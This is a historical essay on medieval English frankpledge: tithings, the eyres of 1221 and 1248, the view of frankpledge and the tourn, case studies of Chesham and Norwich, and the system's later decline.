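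But villagers learned a great deal about one another through gossip, without having to follow anyone about. When Matilda of Acton came under suspicion after her husband's death in Gloucestershire, the jurors could say that he had often beaten her and accused her of being unfaithful, that she used to go back to her father's house, and that other men had come home with her and threatened him. In another case, neighbours suspected William de Fonte and his son because a merchant had gone to stay at their house and nobody had seen him leave it alive. Seizing a suspect was harder, and a man had good reason to wait for someone else to start.

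### Gloucestershire in 1221 and 1248

The best evidence about flight comes from two Gloucestershire eyres that Summerson compares. His figures mostly cover killings, because the clerks of 1221 recorded few thieves and robbers. This limits their use, since the early laws on surety were mainly about theft, and a man who had killed someone in a brawl had an unusually strong reason to run.

| | Eyre of 1221 | Eyre of 1248 |
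|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Nearly 18 years | 7 years |
| Killings | About 363 | 148 |
| Killings per year | About 20 | About 21 |
| Killings by unknown people | 184 | 38 |
| Suspects already outlawed, or facing outlawry after the eyre | 137 | 111 |
| Form of tithing | Some small groups, some whole villages | Small groups only |

In the counts in Summerson's article for the period before 1221, about five killers had been outlawed or soon would be for every one who was hanged. The ratio of fugitives to people who stood trial must have been lower, because he does not count suspects whom juries acquitted. But even if juries acquitted many suspects, flight would still have been a very common response to an accusation of killing.

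The whole-village tithings disappeared from the records between the two eyres. Summerson thinks officials had tightened the system because villages had grown too large for all their men to watch one another. This fits the incentive formula, since each member of a smaller group bore a larger share of the penalty. But no surviving order explains the change, and officials may have wanted shorter lists with a named man in charge of each.

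Communities became much better at naming killers, but not obviously better at holding them. Unknown people committed half the killings in the 1221 figures but only about a quarter in the 1248 figures. However, for every 100 killings with a named suspect, the number of people who had been or would be outlawed rose from about 77 in 1221 (137 for 179 killings) to about 101 in 1248 (111 for 110 killings).

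The ratio looks bad for the smaller tithings, but it is a rough measure. One killing could have several suspects, and men were often suspected because they had fled, so better reporting could have added many names of people who had already gone. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that breaking up the large tithings sharply reduced flight.

Better reporting may not have come from the tithings either. The government made village watches regular in 1233, and watchmen who stopped strangers at night would have kept out some of the gangs behind the unsolved killings. In the small hundred of Pucklechurch, unknown attackers had committed twelve of the thirteen killings recorded in 1221, in two raids. A tithing could not control attackers from elsewhere, however its members divided their penalties.

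Summerson finds one sign that tithings reduced violence. In 1248, Berkeley hundred had no tithings of any kind, and it had 23 killings, nearly twice as many as the next worst hundred. He infers that the rest of the county might have suffered more without the reorganisation. This is possible, but he seems to compare numbers of killings without allowing for population. Whatever kept tithings out of Berkeley might also have weakened other kinds of policing there.

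Northumberland probably never had frankpledge, yet its eyres of 1256 and 1279 suggest that it had much less crime than Gloucestershire. Summerson attributes the difference to Gloucestershire's woods, good roads and large port at Bristol, which attracted people on the move. This explanation is reasonable, but with so many other differences between the two counties, comparing them can tell us little about tithings.

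### The men who came to court

The Gloucestershire roll of 1221 lists 56 fugitives who belonged to tithings and 38 who belonged to neither a tithing nor a mainpast. But the clerks did not record the tithings of convicted men, including the 27 killers who were hanged, so the roll does not show what proportion of accused tithing members fled.

If all 27 men who stood trial were tithing members, then 56 of 83 tithing members escaped trial, or about two-thirds, compared with all 38 outsiders. If all 27 were outsiders, then every tithing member escaped, compared with 38 of 65 outsiders, or 58 per cent. Both extremes are unlikely, but the roll is consistent with tithings that helped a great deal and with tithings that made no difference, even before allowing for acquittals and for the forty or so fugitives whose status the clerks did not record.

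The view that frankpledge worked through cases that left no trace rests mainly on this gap in the records. If a tithing persuaded a member to face the justices, the clerk had no reason to mention it. If the members stopped a man from stealing, no court would have heard about it. Some suspects may also have paid for what they took without going to court. In Durham, a man suspected of stealing cattle compensated the owners on the advice of the priest who had heard his confession.

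The Durham case is known only because jurors mentioned it at the eyre of 1242–43, and there were probably many others like it. However, it is poor evidence for tithings, since frankpledge had probably not reached Durham. The man had a priest to urge him to pay, and perhaps relatives and a lord as well. Hidden successes like this could be credited to the shared penalty only if something linked them to a tithing.

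### Failure, hidden success or money

Maitland thought medieval criminal law was "exceedingly inefficient", but he also believed that only regular money penalties could teach ordinary men their duties as unpaid policemen. Summerson objects to judging the system by the number of hangings. He accepts that Maitland was broadly right about Gloucestershire before 1221, because half the killings had no known culprit and many men who should have been in tithings were not. But he defends the system by arguing that it could do better, as it did in 1248.

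He also counts outlawry as a partial success, but it often came late. For nearly all the Gloucestershire fugitives of 1221, the process began only at the eyre, in some cases perhaps more than fifteen years after they had fled. At the Essex eyre of 1248, only two killers were already outlaws, while 55 still faced the process. Village gossip and local court reports would have made many of these men known sooner, but for years nobody could lawfully treat them as outlaws.

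A more cynical reading is that the king wanted the money. ORB, an online reference book for medieval studies, notes that the court accounts it translates contain much less about why people committed crimes than about whom the court could fine and what it could confiscate. The justices' habit of charging a tithing as soon as they learned its name fits this view.

The sums from fugitives' tithings were small, though. If all 56 of the Gloucestershire tithings had paid half a mark, the king would have received £18 13s. 4d., or about a pound for each year since the last eyre. Payments for thieves would have increased this, perhaps by a lot. Even so, justices who cared only about money would have done better to look for rich people with something to hide. In a single Buckinghamshire case of 1262, two men arrested an unknown woman on suspicion of theft and beat her to death, and somebody buried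 her without calling the coroner. Two prominent men afterwards offered twenty marks each, £26 13s. 4d. in total.

The woman's death also shows that villagers could be eager, even violent, in policing people for whom no tithing would have to pay. They had no kinship with a stranger, and his friends were unlikely to seek revenge. The shared penalty cannot explain this zeal. Fear of outsiders explains it better, and that fear gave villagers a reason to care who belonged to a tithing.

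The main use of the tithings themselves was therefore more likely registration than revenue. The heavier penalty for a fugitive outside frankpledge, such as the one at Steeple Barton, gave villages a strong reason to enrol their men, even if some later ran away. Tithings enrolled very poor people, including fugitives who owned nothing a court could seize.

London had a similar rule. According to a text of 1231 in ORB's *Requirement to be in frankpledge*, nobody could live in the city like a citizen for more than three nights without finding two guarantors, "and thus being in frankpledge". With only two guarantors, neither could easily leave the work to the other. A householder could also refuse a lodger who had no guarantors. The rule established who was responsible for a newcomer before he had done anything wrong.

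The evidence from Gloucestershire suggests that tithings failed to deal with killers, in the narrow sense that so many named suspects never stood trial. Registration seems to have worked better, because even when the tithings failed in 1221, the justices still had names, places and neighbours to question. It is still unclear whether tithings were better at holding thieves, which matters because thieves were probably the people they dealt with most often.

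### Evidence that could settle the question

The most useful discovery would be a run of local court rolls that recorded the tithing of every accused man, including those who came to court. Historians could then compare how often tithing members and other men accused of similar crimes fled. If tithing members fled just as often, the idea that tithings had successes that the records don't show would be much less convincing.

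Comparing tithings of different sizes would test the effect of the shared penalty more directly. If free-riding mattered, men in whole-village tithings should have escaped more often than men in groups of ten, at least where the penalty was the same. The rolls would need to show how many members paid, because a few prosperous men might have covered everyone else's share and so had stronger reasons to act than the formula suggests.

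Counting how often people raised the hue and cry would not measure neighbours' effort in policing, because they raised it for several purposes, including giving notice of a death and supporting a later accusation. *The Hue and Cry in Thirteenth-Century England* (Duggan, 2019) illustrates this with a Bedfordshire case from 1275, in which Godfrey le Steadman killed Robert Field with an axe. The coroner's roll recorded that the woman who found the body and Robert's sister both raised the hue, but this does not prove that anybody ran after Godfrey.

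Another test is to compare counties with different arrangements. Burt measures disorder under Edward I in Shropshire, Warwickshire and Kent. Shropshire men said that they had no tithings, while Warwickshire had them and Kent divided its people into local borghs. Burt studies the effects of royal government, so a test of frankpledge would need separate figures for men who fled and men who stood trial. It would also have to allow for the Welsh border, because Shropshire suspects could flee across it.

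Payment records could help test the claim about revenue. If the exchequer pursued tithings for every half-mark but took no interest in whether sheriffs arrested the fugitives, money was probably the main concern. If justices reduced the penalty for men who had searched hard, they were trying to change behaviour. The Oxfordshire justices asked villages, which had more men to send and much more to lose, about their efforts, but they do not seem to have asked tithings.

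## The view of frankpledge: inspection, court and source of income

The view of frankpledge existed to keep the tithings full in the years between visits by the king's travelling justices, who asked which tithing a man belonged to only after he had run away. The sheriff held the view on his tourn through the hundreds, while many lords and towns held it for their own people. By the end of the thirteenth century, the view was also the court where villagers answered for blocked ditches, short measures and bloody fights, and sureties took up only a small part of the day.

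### A day at the tourn

The tourn met twice a year at a customary place, after Easter and after Michaelmas (29 September). The hundred's bailiff announced the day, and each village sent its reeve and four other men, or each tithing sent its head. In some places both may have gone. Pollock and Maitland, who reconstructed the procedure as it stood at the end of the thirteenth century, thought that most of these men were villeins. At least twelve freeholders also had to attend, and in strict theory every freeholder in the hundred should have come.

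If the sheriff followed the order of the surviving lists of questions, he dealt with the tithings first. Where a written roll existed, his clerk could go through the names under each chief pledge. Elsewhere the chief pledge had to say from memory who had died, who had moved and which boys had turned twelve. New members took their oath. A man who should have been in a tithing but was not could expect an amercement, and so could anyone who had lodged him. Chief pledges could also be fined. In 1325 the court at Chesham in Buckinghamshire fined eight of them because men were missing from their tithings, as Marshall shows in *The View of Frankpledge in the Chilterns*.

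The sheriff then put a list of questions, called the articles of the view, to the men from the villages, who answered with presentments. A reeve might report that one neighbour had stolen a horse, that another had ploughed up part of the road and that three women had sold ale above the legal price. The twelve freeholders could reject any answer they thought false or add anything the villagers had left out. The sheriff could therefore use the villagers' knowledge and have it checked by men who were not under the same lord's control.

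The sheriff ordered the arrest of the horse thief, who would stay in prison or on bail until the king's justices came. He declared the ploughman and the ale-sellers to be in mercy, and in these minor cases he seems to have been the only judge. The affeerers, local men sworn for the purpose, then set the amount each offender owed. Magna Carta, in a clause that Hopkins quotes, had already required neighbours' sworn evidence for royal amercements. The affeerers would know what each offender could afford, for example that one ale-seller had a prosperous husband and another was poor with six children.

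In a private view, the lord's steward took the sheriff's place and asked the same questions. He often swore in the chief pledges as the jury. This saved trouble but removed the second check on accusations, because the same men now made and confirmed them.

### What the sheriff could do, and how often

According to the *Leges Henrici Primi*, the full hundred court met twice a year to check the tithings. Henry II greatly expanded this court's work in the Assize of Clarendon of 1166, when he ordered sheriffs to inquire about robbers, murderers and thieves on the oath of twelve men from each hundred and four from each village. He also forbade anyone, inside a castle or outside it, to keep a sheriff off their land when he came to view the frankpledges. Even the honour of Wallingford, a large group of estates with unusual privileges, had to admit him.

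Villagers who came to prove that their tithings were full could now also expect questions about crime. Henry had meant both justices and sheriffs to run the first inquiries, but according to The Magna Carta Project, the records suggest that county officials did the work in at least half of England. This gave those officials a good deal of power over anyone who had enemies. By 1170 the king was asking whether anybody had been accused out of hatred or for a reward, and whether anybody had paid to be let off.

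Kings kept the sheriff as a collector of accusations but gradually stopped him from trying the serious ones. According to Glanvill, a law-book from late in Henry II's reign, he could still try theft, along with "brawlings, beatings, and even wounding". In 1215, Magna Carta forbade sheriffs and other royal officials to try pleas of the crown, the cases reserved to the king, which included the gravest crimes. A sheriff on his tourn could therefore lock up a suspected killer but could not hang him. He could deal with only small offences from start to finish, which must have encouraged him to look for plenty of them.

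People thought the sheriff came too often. In 1204 King John granted Devon a charter that limited the sheriff to one tourn a year. He could make further visits to arrest suspects or keep the peace, provided that he took nothing for himself. The men of Devon evidently believed that he made many of his visits for his own profit.

Under chapter 42 of the Magna Carta of 1217, sheriffs throughout the country could make their tourn no more than twice a year, after Easter and after Michaelmas, and only in the usual place. The sheriff was to hold the view of frankpledge at Michaelmas, to make sure that the peace was kept and the tithings were whole, and to take no more for it than sheriffs had taken under Henry II. On a strict reading, the Easter tourn was therefore already a criminal court without an inspection of the tithings. Private lords did not necessarily observe this distinction, and most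 of the early Chesham views took place at Easter.

The same chapter preserved the liberties that anyone had held under Henry II or acquired since. A lord could cite it to justify keeping the sheriff off his land, although the Assize of Clarendon had forbidden lords to do this.

The Statute of Marlborough of 1267 excused bishops, abbots, earls, barons and members of religious houses from the tourn unless the sheriff had a special reason to require them. A man with land in several hundreds had to attend only where he lived. These rules were sensible, since an earl could not attend dozens of tourns every spring, but they left the duty to smaller landholders and villagers, who were less able to resist a greedy official.

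### From missing sureties to bad ale

Lists of articles varied from place to place. The one that later lawyers treated as standard is the so-called Statute for View of Frankpledge, traditionally dated to 1325. It reads like a questionnaire for a presiding officer, and much of it matches what courts had been asking for decades. Of more than thirty questions, only a handful near the beginning concern tithings:

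| Subject | Examples from the 1325 list | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Sureties | Whether the chief pledges and their tithings had come; who was outside a tithing, and who had taken him in | Enrolment and amercement |
| Serious crime | Housebreakers, habitual thieves and people who sheltered them; rape; forging or clipping coins; outlaws who had returned without permission | Arrest, and trial before the king's justices |
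| Small thefts and violence | Stealing geese, hens or sheaves; bloodshed; a hue and cry that nobody followed | Amercement |
| Nuisances | Blocked paths, diverted streams, removed boundary marks, walls or ditches that harmed the neighbours | Amercement and an order to put things right |
| Food and trade | Breaking the assize of bread and ale; false weights; buying by a large measure and selling by a small one | Amercement, or public punishment for hardened offenders |
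| Suspicious people | Men who haunted taverns with no known income; men who slept by day, went about at night and lived well on nothing | Depended on what the jurors suspected |
| Rights of the king or lord | Runaway villeins; services that people had stopped performing | Steps to recover what was due |

The assize of bread and ale was a set of royal rules that tied the weight of a loaf and the price of ale to the price of grain.

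Some of these questions followed from the inspection. A court checking that every man had sureties had to ask about lodgers, and jurors who suspected a man because he lived well without working suspected that nobody could answer for him. An accused thief's tithing had to produce him, so it made sense to take the accusation where his chief pledge was present.

Offences involving ale and ditches are harder to explain in this way, because no tithing owed half a mark when a member blocked a stream. Convenience is the most likely reason the view covered them. Getting sworn men from every village into one field was difficult, but once they were there, asking another question took little effort and could bring in money. These offenders also usually stayed at home, so the court could charge them directly, whereas if a thief fled it could charge only his neighbours.

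### Head-money, fixed payments and amercements

A view could produce income even if nobody had done anything wrong. Where a manor charged the tithing-penny, also called head-money, every tithing member owed it each year, so the manor had a financial reason to keep a complete roll. Pollock and Maitland list "tithingpenny" among the many payments from which royal charters freed favoured landowners.

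Other communities paid a fixed lump sum, often known as cert money or the common fine. This was meant to give the sheriff or lord a predictable income and protect villagers from sudden increases by new officials. But in Kent in 1274–75, juries complained, as others had in 1259, that officials had increased the sums due at the lawday, the local name for the tourn. They also accused the archbishop of Canterbury's bailiffs of holding three lawdays a year instead of two.

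In *The Kent Hundred Rolls*, Ward connects such demands with the rents that bailiffs paid for their posts. A bailiff had once rented the lathe of Aylesford, one of the districts into which Kent grouped its hundreds, for £10 a year, but by 1273–74 his successor was paying more than £25. Covering the increase from threepenny amercements alone would have taken more than 1,200 extra amercements a year. The bailiff had other sources of income, but the higher rent still gave him a strong reason to amerce people over ditches. The sheriffs who set these rents were themselves under pressure because the king wanted more from each county.

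Amercements for breaking the assize of ale became something like a licence fee, though the court still called them a punishment. Manorial jurors regularly reported that every brewer in the village had broken the assize, and every brewer paid. The king's lawyers objected that lords were taking money from persistent offenders who ought by law to suffer in the pillory or the tumbrel, a device for exposing them to public ridicule. Lords had little reason to change, because brewers who paid every year were a steady source of income that would end if they gave up brewing.

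### How lords and towns acquired the view

Henry II insisted in 1166 that the sheriff inspect every tithing in person. A century later, large numbers of people never appeared before the sheriff. The view of frankpledge was probably the most common franchise, the lawyers' term for a royal right in private hands. Some lords let the sheriff attend their views, but many excluded him.

A few lords had clear permission to hold a view. King John granted the monks of Norwich a view in their own court, with a royal officer present and no other lord's men included. Other lords had charters that freed their people from frankpledge. They argued that if their men did not have to attend the sheriff's view, they must have the right to hold their own. The king's lawyers replied, in cases against the bishop of Winchester, the Knights Hospitaller and the prior of Coventry, that an exemption was not a grant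 of jurisdiction. Each time, the judges put off a decision.

Most lords had no charter for the view and relied on long use, though in some cases the practice was fairly recent. Ward describes how the village of Shipbourne in Kent stopped attending its hundred court at about the time of the battle of Lewes in 1264, when Henry III had lost control of the kingdom. Ten years later its people were going to the earl of Gloucester's court at Tonbridge. William de Montchensy took half of the tithing of Boughton Monchelsea out of its hundred in the same period.

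These details come from the Hundred Rolls, the records of an inquiry that Edward I ordered soon after returning from crusade in 1274. Between November 1274 and March 1275, pairs of commissioners toured groups of counties and put more than forty questions to a jury from each hundred. The king wanted to know which of his rights other people had taken and what his officials had been doing in his name. Helen Cam, a historian who studied the rolls, calculated that 358 of England's 628 hundreds were in private hands.

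The jurors also complained about officials. One Kentish tithing had been cleared of knowing about a felon's theft, but two officials still made it pay them a total of £3, nine times the half-mark that a tithing commonly owed for losing a suspect. A bailiff called Hugh de Wy collected two marks from thirty-two men to take them off juries, mostly at sixpence or a shilling each. The rolls give only the jurors' side, and juries had their own reasons to complain about withdrawals, which left the rest of the hundred with more to pay. But complaints about officials appear in so many hundreds that they can hardly all be invented.

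After the inquiry, Edward challenged the franchises rather than campaigning against corrupt bailiffs. From 1278 his judges required lords to show *quo warranto*, by what warrant, they held their courts, and his lawyers made some ambitious arguments. When the bishop of Ely produced royal charters going back to King Edgar, Gilbert of Thornton answered that they made no difference, because every new king counted as a child for this purpose and could take back whatever his predecessors had given away.

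The lawyers also raised narrower objections. They claimed that a lord could hold a view only for a whole village, and that he needed at least twelve tithings so that nobody would be punished without the oath of twelve chief pledges. In practice, views were often much less orderly. The Hospitallers in Rutland held theirs for twelve tenants in one place, twelve in another, and one or two in each of several more.

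If the courts had accepted all this, Pollock and Maitland thought, about half of the existing franchises would have disappeared. But the judges gave few final decisions, and in 1290 Edward agreed that continuous use since the coronation of Richard I in 1189 was a good enough answer. He had stopped new franchises from growing up unnoticed and had recovered others, including several that the earl of Gloucester had taken in Kent, though the great churches there mostly kept theirs. Forfeited franchises were often for sale again, so it is hard to see the king's campaign as purely a matter of principle.

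Towns wanted the view for some of the same reasons as lords. Under Richard I, the citizens of Norwich took over the running of their city in return for a yearly rent, and their own bailiffs later presided over its leets. At Lynn, in the same county, the bishop of Norwich kept the leet and his steward presided. An agreement of 1309, summarised by ORB, permanently gave the mayor and community the leet's profits, except the amercements for bread, for £40 a year. This gave the bishop a fixed income, while the town bore the risk that the profits would fall below £40 in some years.

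### Chesham, 1330

Robert de Vere, earl of Oxford, was lord of Chesham Higham, the largest manor in Chesham, a small town with scattered hamlets in the Chiltern hills. Although he was not lord of the whole place, Marshall finds that he held views for all of it from at least 1314. He may have had a rival, since an entry of 1308 records an order for John du Brok to show by what right he had taken the view for himself. In 1329 the earl obtained a royal grant, which after the settlement of 1290 was the safe course for a lord who could not prove that his family had held the view since 1189.

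His first view under the grant met on 14 April 1330, the Saturday after Easter. The chief pledges began by handing over 5s. 9d. in head-money. The custom of the manor was three farthings a head, so the payment covered 92 males aged twelve or over:

69 pence ÷ 0.75 = 92

The clerk next noted that two other lords, John Syfrewast and John le Marchal, should have come but had not. The court excused them. Marshall suggests that excusing them was tactful and also put on record that Syfrewast, who held the other large manor, owed attendance at the earl's court.

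The next ten presentments concerned roads, ditches and bridges. People had lit fires in the road, built pigsties on it and added a strip two feet wide to their own land. The millers collected tolls for the upkeep of the bridges over the river Chess but had let the bridges decay. The ale-tasters, who checked the quality and price of ale, had neglected their work, and the court chose two new ones.

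The most important order concerned the tithings. The chief pledges of both manors had until Michaelmas to make a roll of everyone in their tithings, or face a penalty of 20 shillings. The court elected nine chief pledges for Syfrewast's land, and the jurors produced a list of 88 males who lived in Chesham and were "not in a tithing here". The court fined 76 of them a penny each, eight of them threepence and two of them twopence, and charged the other two nothing:

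(76 × 1) + (8 × 3) + (2 × 2) = 104 pence, or 8s. 8d.

According to Marshall, the 88 were probably Syfrewast's men, who already belonged to tithings that the earl's court had not previously recognised. Parts of the list run in alphabetical order, as if somebody had copied them from earlier lists, and many of the names already appear in the earl's court records. This is a better explanation than that nearly half the men of Chesham had escaped enrolment. If so, the penny was closer to an enrolment charge than a punishment.

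A penny fine would have been a weak punishment anyway. If a man paid a penny when the court noticed him and three farthings when he was enrolled, he would have saved money by staying out unless the court noticed him in at least three years out of four. The 20-shilling penalty threatened against the chief pledges was far more serious, since it was larger than the head-money and the 104 pence combined.

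The chief pledges actually paid the head-money, but the 104 pence is only what the court imposed, and nothing shows how much of it the earl received. Even if he received all of it, the two sums came to 173 pence, or 14s. 5d., plus whatever he made from pigsties and ale. The £40 that Lynn paid its bishop was about fifty-five times the 173 pence.

The wider view does not seem to have increased head-money receipts either. If all 180 males on the two manors had paid three farthings each, the earl would have received 11s. 3d., but the payment recorded in 1338 was 4s. 7¼d., less than in 1330. Either Syfrewast's men were not paying or their money was being recorded elsewhere. Marshall notes that others later contested and frustrated the earl's authority over Chesham as a whole, which makes non-payment quite likely.

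The new arrangement had another disadvantage as a way of catching criminals. The town's two parts and each hamlet now apparently had two tithings, one for the earl's men and one for Syfrewast's. Two men who lived side by side might belong to different tithings, and neither would have to pay if the other fled. This suited the lords, who each kept their own men together. A system designed mainly to make neighbours watch each other would have put those two men in the same tithing.

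### Norwich, 1288 and 1289

Norwich was one of the largest and richest towns in England, and its leet rolls include the earliest to survive from any English borough. William Hudson edited a selection of them in 1892. The city had several leets, each split into smaller divisions, and twelve of the chief pledges in each division served as a jury. The court met once a year.

The Norwich leet court sat for Berstreet, a division of the leet of Conesford, on 8 February 1288. The translation in ORB's *Presentments in the Norwich leet court* shows how hard it could be to assemble a jury. The court discharged Geoffrey de Howe because he had sheltered a man who was not in a tithing. William Calf refused to take the oath until the bailiffs put him in mercy for contempt, and he then completed the jury of twelve.

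The jurors named people who had drawn blood or dug up the highway. They accused Richard Cokard of stealing geese and hens for seven years, complained about a dunghill, and said every brewer in the district was breaking the assize. They also reported Henry de Caumbys, who wandered about at night and dressed well, although nobody knew how he paid for his clothes. Nearly forty years later, the list of 1325 included a question that fitted him almost exactly.

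Five men at Berstreet were, or had recently been, outside a tithing. The roll of 1288 does not record their penalties, but ORB reports that those in the following year's roll ranged from 12 pence to 6s. 8d., with men outside tithings among those who paid least. At 12 pence each, the five would have owed 60 pence, while 92 people at Chesham had paid 69 pence in head-money. For a labourer, 12 pence was about nine days' wages, so a Norwich man had a much stronger reason to enrol than a man at Chesham who risked a penny.

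The Norwich authorities imposed the heaviest penalties on people who traded without being citizens or who bought up goods before they reached the market, because these offences hurt established traders and deprived the city of tolls. The highest penalty was 6s. 8d., or half a mark, so a single dishonest trader could owe as much as a whole tithing that had let a killer escape.

The affeerers did not work from a fixed scale. One man outside a tithing owed two shillings, twice the minimum, because he had married without joining one. The bailiffs cancelled some fines because the offender was poor and others because they decided the accusation was groundless. They fined one chief pledge for falsely accusing a woman. But the court does not seem to have called witnesses, and many of the accused may not have been present. One of the Berstreet jurors, Simon le Prude, had a personal interest in the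 proceedings, because the jury reported a man for breaking down Simon's door.

Because some fines were cancelled, it is risky to treat a list of amercements as a record of income. *The Business of the Leet Courts in Medieval Norwich, 1288–1391* (Sagui, 2019) counts eleven surviving rolls, eight of which record penalties. Only the 1289 roll also records what the city collected, so for the other seven a historian can add up the fines imposed but cannot tell how much was paid. The penalties also did little to stop the most common offences. The same blanket charges against brewers, cooks and fishmongers kept recurring, and ORB suggests that these traders regarded the fines as a cost of doing business.

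### Money or power?

Maitland thought lords probably cared much less about the income from a view than about the power it gave them. Twice a year the villagers, free and unfree, had to appear and "tell tales one of another". The lord's steward learned who was fighting, who was stealing and who had a stranger in the house, and none of it reached the sheriff. Summerson thinks Maitland anticipated modern opinion here. Ward reaches much the same conclusion about Kent, where the revenue tended to be small and lords wanted a firmer hold on tenants who lived far from the main manor.

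A lord was most likely to lose free tenants from his court, because they could take their disputes to the king's courts and many preferred to. The Statute of Marlborough also stopped him from requiring a free tenant to attend his ordinary court unless the terms of the holding or fairly long custom demanded it. The view of frankpledge, however, drew its authority from the king's peace rather than from the tenancy, so both free men and villeins had to answer to it. A lord who held the view could therefore bring back into his court people who might otherwise have had little to do with him.

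The arrangements at Gidding and Dillington in Huntingdonshire also suggest that the right itself mattered. John Engaine held these manors from the abbot of Ramsey. On the day of the view, the abbot's bailiff handed the list of articles to Engaine's steward, took two shillings from the proceeds and left the rest. This was a small sum for a great abbey, but each visit reminded everyone present that Engaine held the court under the abbot.

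Maitland's argument that lords valued the view more for power than for money is weaker where the sums were large. Lynn's £40 a year was a substantial sum, and Pollock and Maitland themselves say that lords made a considerable profit from ale. The two motives were also hard to separate in practice, since a steward who could amerce a villager for a badly placed pigsty had power over him and could make money from it. The argument best fits a place like Chesham, where the earl went to some trouble to get a royal grant, a second set of chief pledges and 88 new names, but apparently received no more head-money than before.

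Maitland added that the tenants probably gained too, because they could settle their affairs without interference from outsiders. The conduct of the Kentish bailiffs helps explain why a villager might prefer his lord's steward to the sheriff. But lords' officials could be just as bad. The Kent jurors reported that the prior of Christ Church's bailiff had maliciously seized property from two men, who lost £5 and £2.

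How much control a lord gained depended on what his officials did with the information. At Chesham they were slow to use it. In 1350 the court ordered the chief pledges to hand over unpaid head-money, because they had the names, and threatened them with a penalty of ten shillings. Marshall finds no sign that anyone paid. The first evidence of a clerk consulting the tithing roll comes from October 1400, seventy years after the earl's great enrolment, when he found from it that sixteen men had failed to come.

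## Why the system decayed

The eyre was the main court in which a tithing could be penalised for a fugitive. Regular eyres had been over for more than a century by October 1400, but the earl's officials were still keeping track of tithings. That month, the clerk at Chesham went through the tithing roll to find out who had missed the court there.

Godfrey writes that frankpledge "finally fell into disuse under the Tudors", who ruled from 1485 to 1603. That is about right for enrolment in tithings. But the tithing's liability for fugitives had mostly gone long before, and the court that inspected the tithings lasted much longer:

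| Part of the system | When it ended | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for fugitives | Mostly after 1294, with occasional revivals until the 1340s | The end of regular eyres |
| Enrolment in tithings | At different dates, in some places not before the late sixteenth century | Presentments of men outside tithings; payments by members |
| The view or leet | Gradually, between the sixteenth century and the nineteenth; a few leets still meet | Court rolls; the appointment of constables |

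These dates are approximate because no king or parliament ordered villages to stop enrolling men. They are based on when clerks stopped mentioning tithings, which may have been some years before or after villagers stopped enrolling men in them.

### The end of the eyre

The justices in eyre reviewed every serious crime since their last visit, including those whose suspects had fled, and so they fined the tithings of fugitives. Musson explains that other royal judges had already taken over the trial of prisoners in the county gaols by the time Edward I suspended the eyre in 1294. These assize justices travelled on regular circuits and tried only suspects in custody, whose tithings owed nothing because the suspects had been caught.

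The king's judges did not visit the counties less often after 1294. Justices with wide powers to hear criminal cases toured the counties in the early fourteenth century, and the court of King's Bench, which normally sat at Westminster, also travelled. It came to Lincolnshire about once every eighteen months between 1323 and 1339.

A fine imposed every eighteen months would have been a better incentive than one imposed every seven years. In the example of the ten-man tithing, the seven-year wait between eyres made a member's expected saving feel like only about 1.7 pence. With a visit every eighteen months, it would have felt like 2.2 pence, more than the 2 pence his effort cost him. But the travelling judges mostly heard complaints and accusations against particular people. They had no fixed duty to review every fugitive of the past several years and ask about his tithing.

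The crown could have given them that duty, but it probably had little financial reason to. Even in a county with as many fugitives as Gloucestershire, the tithings of suspected killers had been worth only about a pound a year.

Eyres occasionally came back. At the Kent eyre of 1313–14, the foreman of each jury had to give its answers aloud in English, and the court accepted them only if they matched the French version the clerk had read out. Local people therefore still had to prepare for the old questions, although most counties could reasonably expect never to hear them again.

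The end of the eyre best explains why tithings stopped paying regular fines for fugitives, because the eyre had imposed those fines. Some tithings may still have paid for fugitives afterwards, since a lord's court could also penalise chief pledges. The Chesham court did so in 1325, but for failing to enrol men rather than for failing to produce a suspect. The end of the eyre does not explain why Chesham was still enrolling men a century later.

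### The Statute of Winchester

Edward I had started to rely on other methods nine years before he suspended the eyre. The Statute of Winchester of 1285 opened with a complaint that robbery, killing and arson were becoming more common, and that jurors would rather let crimes against strangers go unpunished than accuse local people. After more than a century of compulsory tithings, the government evidently thought neighbours were not policing one another well enough.

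The statute required the whole hundred, including any private franchises inside it, to repay a robbery victim's loss unless its people produced the robbers. A merchant robbed on the road could therefore recover his money from the hundred, whereas a tithing's half-mark would have gone to the king.

Villages also had to keep a watch every night from Ascension Day, in May or early June, to Michaelmas. Four or six men served in each village, depending on its size, and they held any passing stranger until morning. Two constables in each hundred inspected the weapons that every man between fifteen and sixty had to own.

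The night watch was a more practical way to catch a thief than fining his neighbours several years later. Each watchman knew which nights he had to serve, and anyone who stayed at home risked being noticed. Watchmen could also stop strangers from distant tithings.

However, villages had constables before the tithings failed, and the two systems lasted side by side for centuries. Henry III ordered villages to appoint one or two constables as early as 1242, when frankpledge was at its height. At Little Downham in Cambridgeshire, constables appear in the records from at least 1329 to 1579, and the village had chief pledges throughout that time. The statute could still have made the tithing's liability less necessary.

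### Constables and justices of the peace

The Downham evidence comes from *Manorial Officeholding in Late Medieval and Early Modern England, 1300-1600* (Gibbs, 2018), which uses the court rolls of Downham, Horstead in Norfolk, and Worfield in Shropshire. Gibbs collected more than 15,000 presentments by their officers and compared what the officers reported from decade to decade.

The Worfield rolls show constables doing what a tithing was supposed to do. In 1424 the constables, Stephen Stanlowe and John Bromley, captured John atte Yate on suspicion of felony, held him for three days and nights, and delivered him to the sheriff's gaol at Shrewsbury. In 1405 the lord's steward had rewarded the constables and the village of Hallon for catching a thief, John Child, by giving them his goods, whereas a tithing could only have avoided a loss by making an arrest.

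By the end of the sixteenth century, Worfield was also repaying its constables' expenses, which came to more than £11 in 1589. Landholders paid a local rate based on how much land they had. The constables' accounts for the following decade include the cost of guarding prisoners, sending soldiers to musters and answering the hue and cry from neighbouring villages. This arrangement dealt with the main weakness of the shared fine, because a particular man had to act and his neighbours had to contribute to his expenses whether or not they would have joined a search themselves.

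The constables increasingly worked for the justices of the peace, local landowners whom the king commissioned to keep order in their counties. The justices developed from the keepers of the peace of the thirteenth and early fourteenth centuries. From the 1360s they held sessions four times a year, so accusers no longer had to wait for an eyre. The sheriff's tourn lost most of its remaining importance in 1461, when a statute required sheriffs to send the accusations made there to the justices instead of acting on them.

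Lords' leets, which that statute left in place, lost their criminal business later and less evenly. At Worfield, the leet jury gave its last detailed report of a serious crime in 1499, after an armed man broke into a house and stole 22 pence from a clergyman. The manor's officers averaged 104 presentments a decade for breaches of the peace from the 1350s to the 1520s, and 34 a decade after that. Horstead had almost none after 1560, while Downham still had six to nine a decade until the 1580s.

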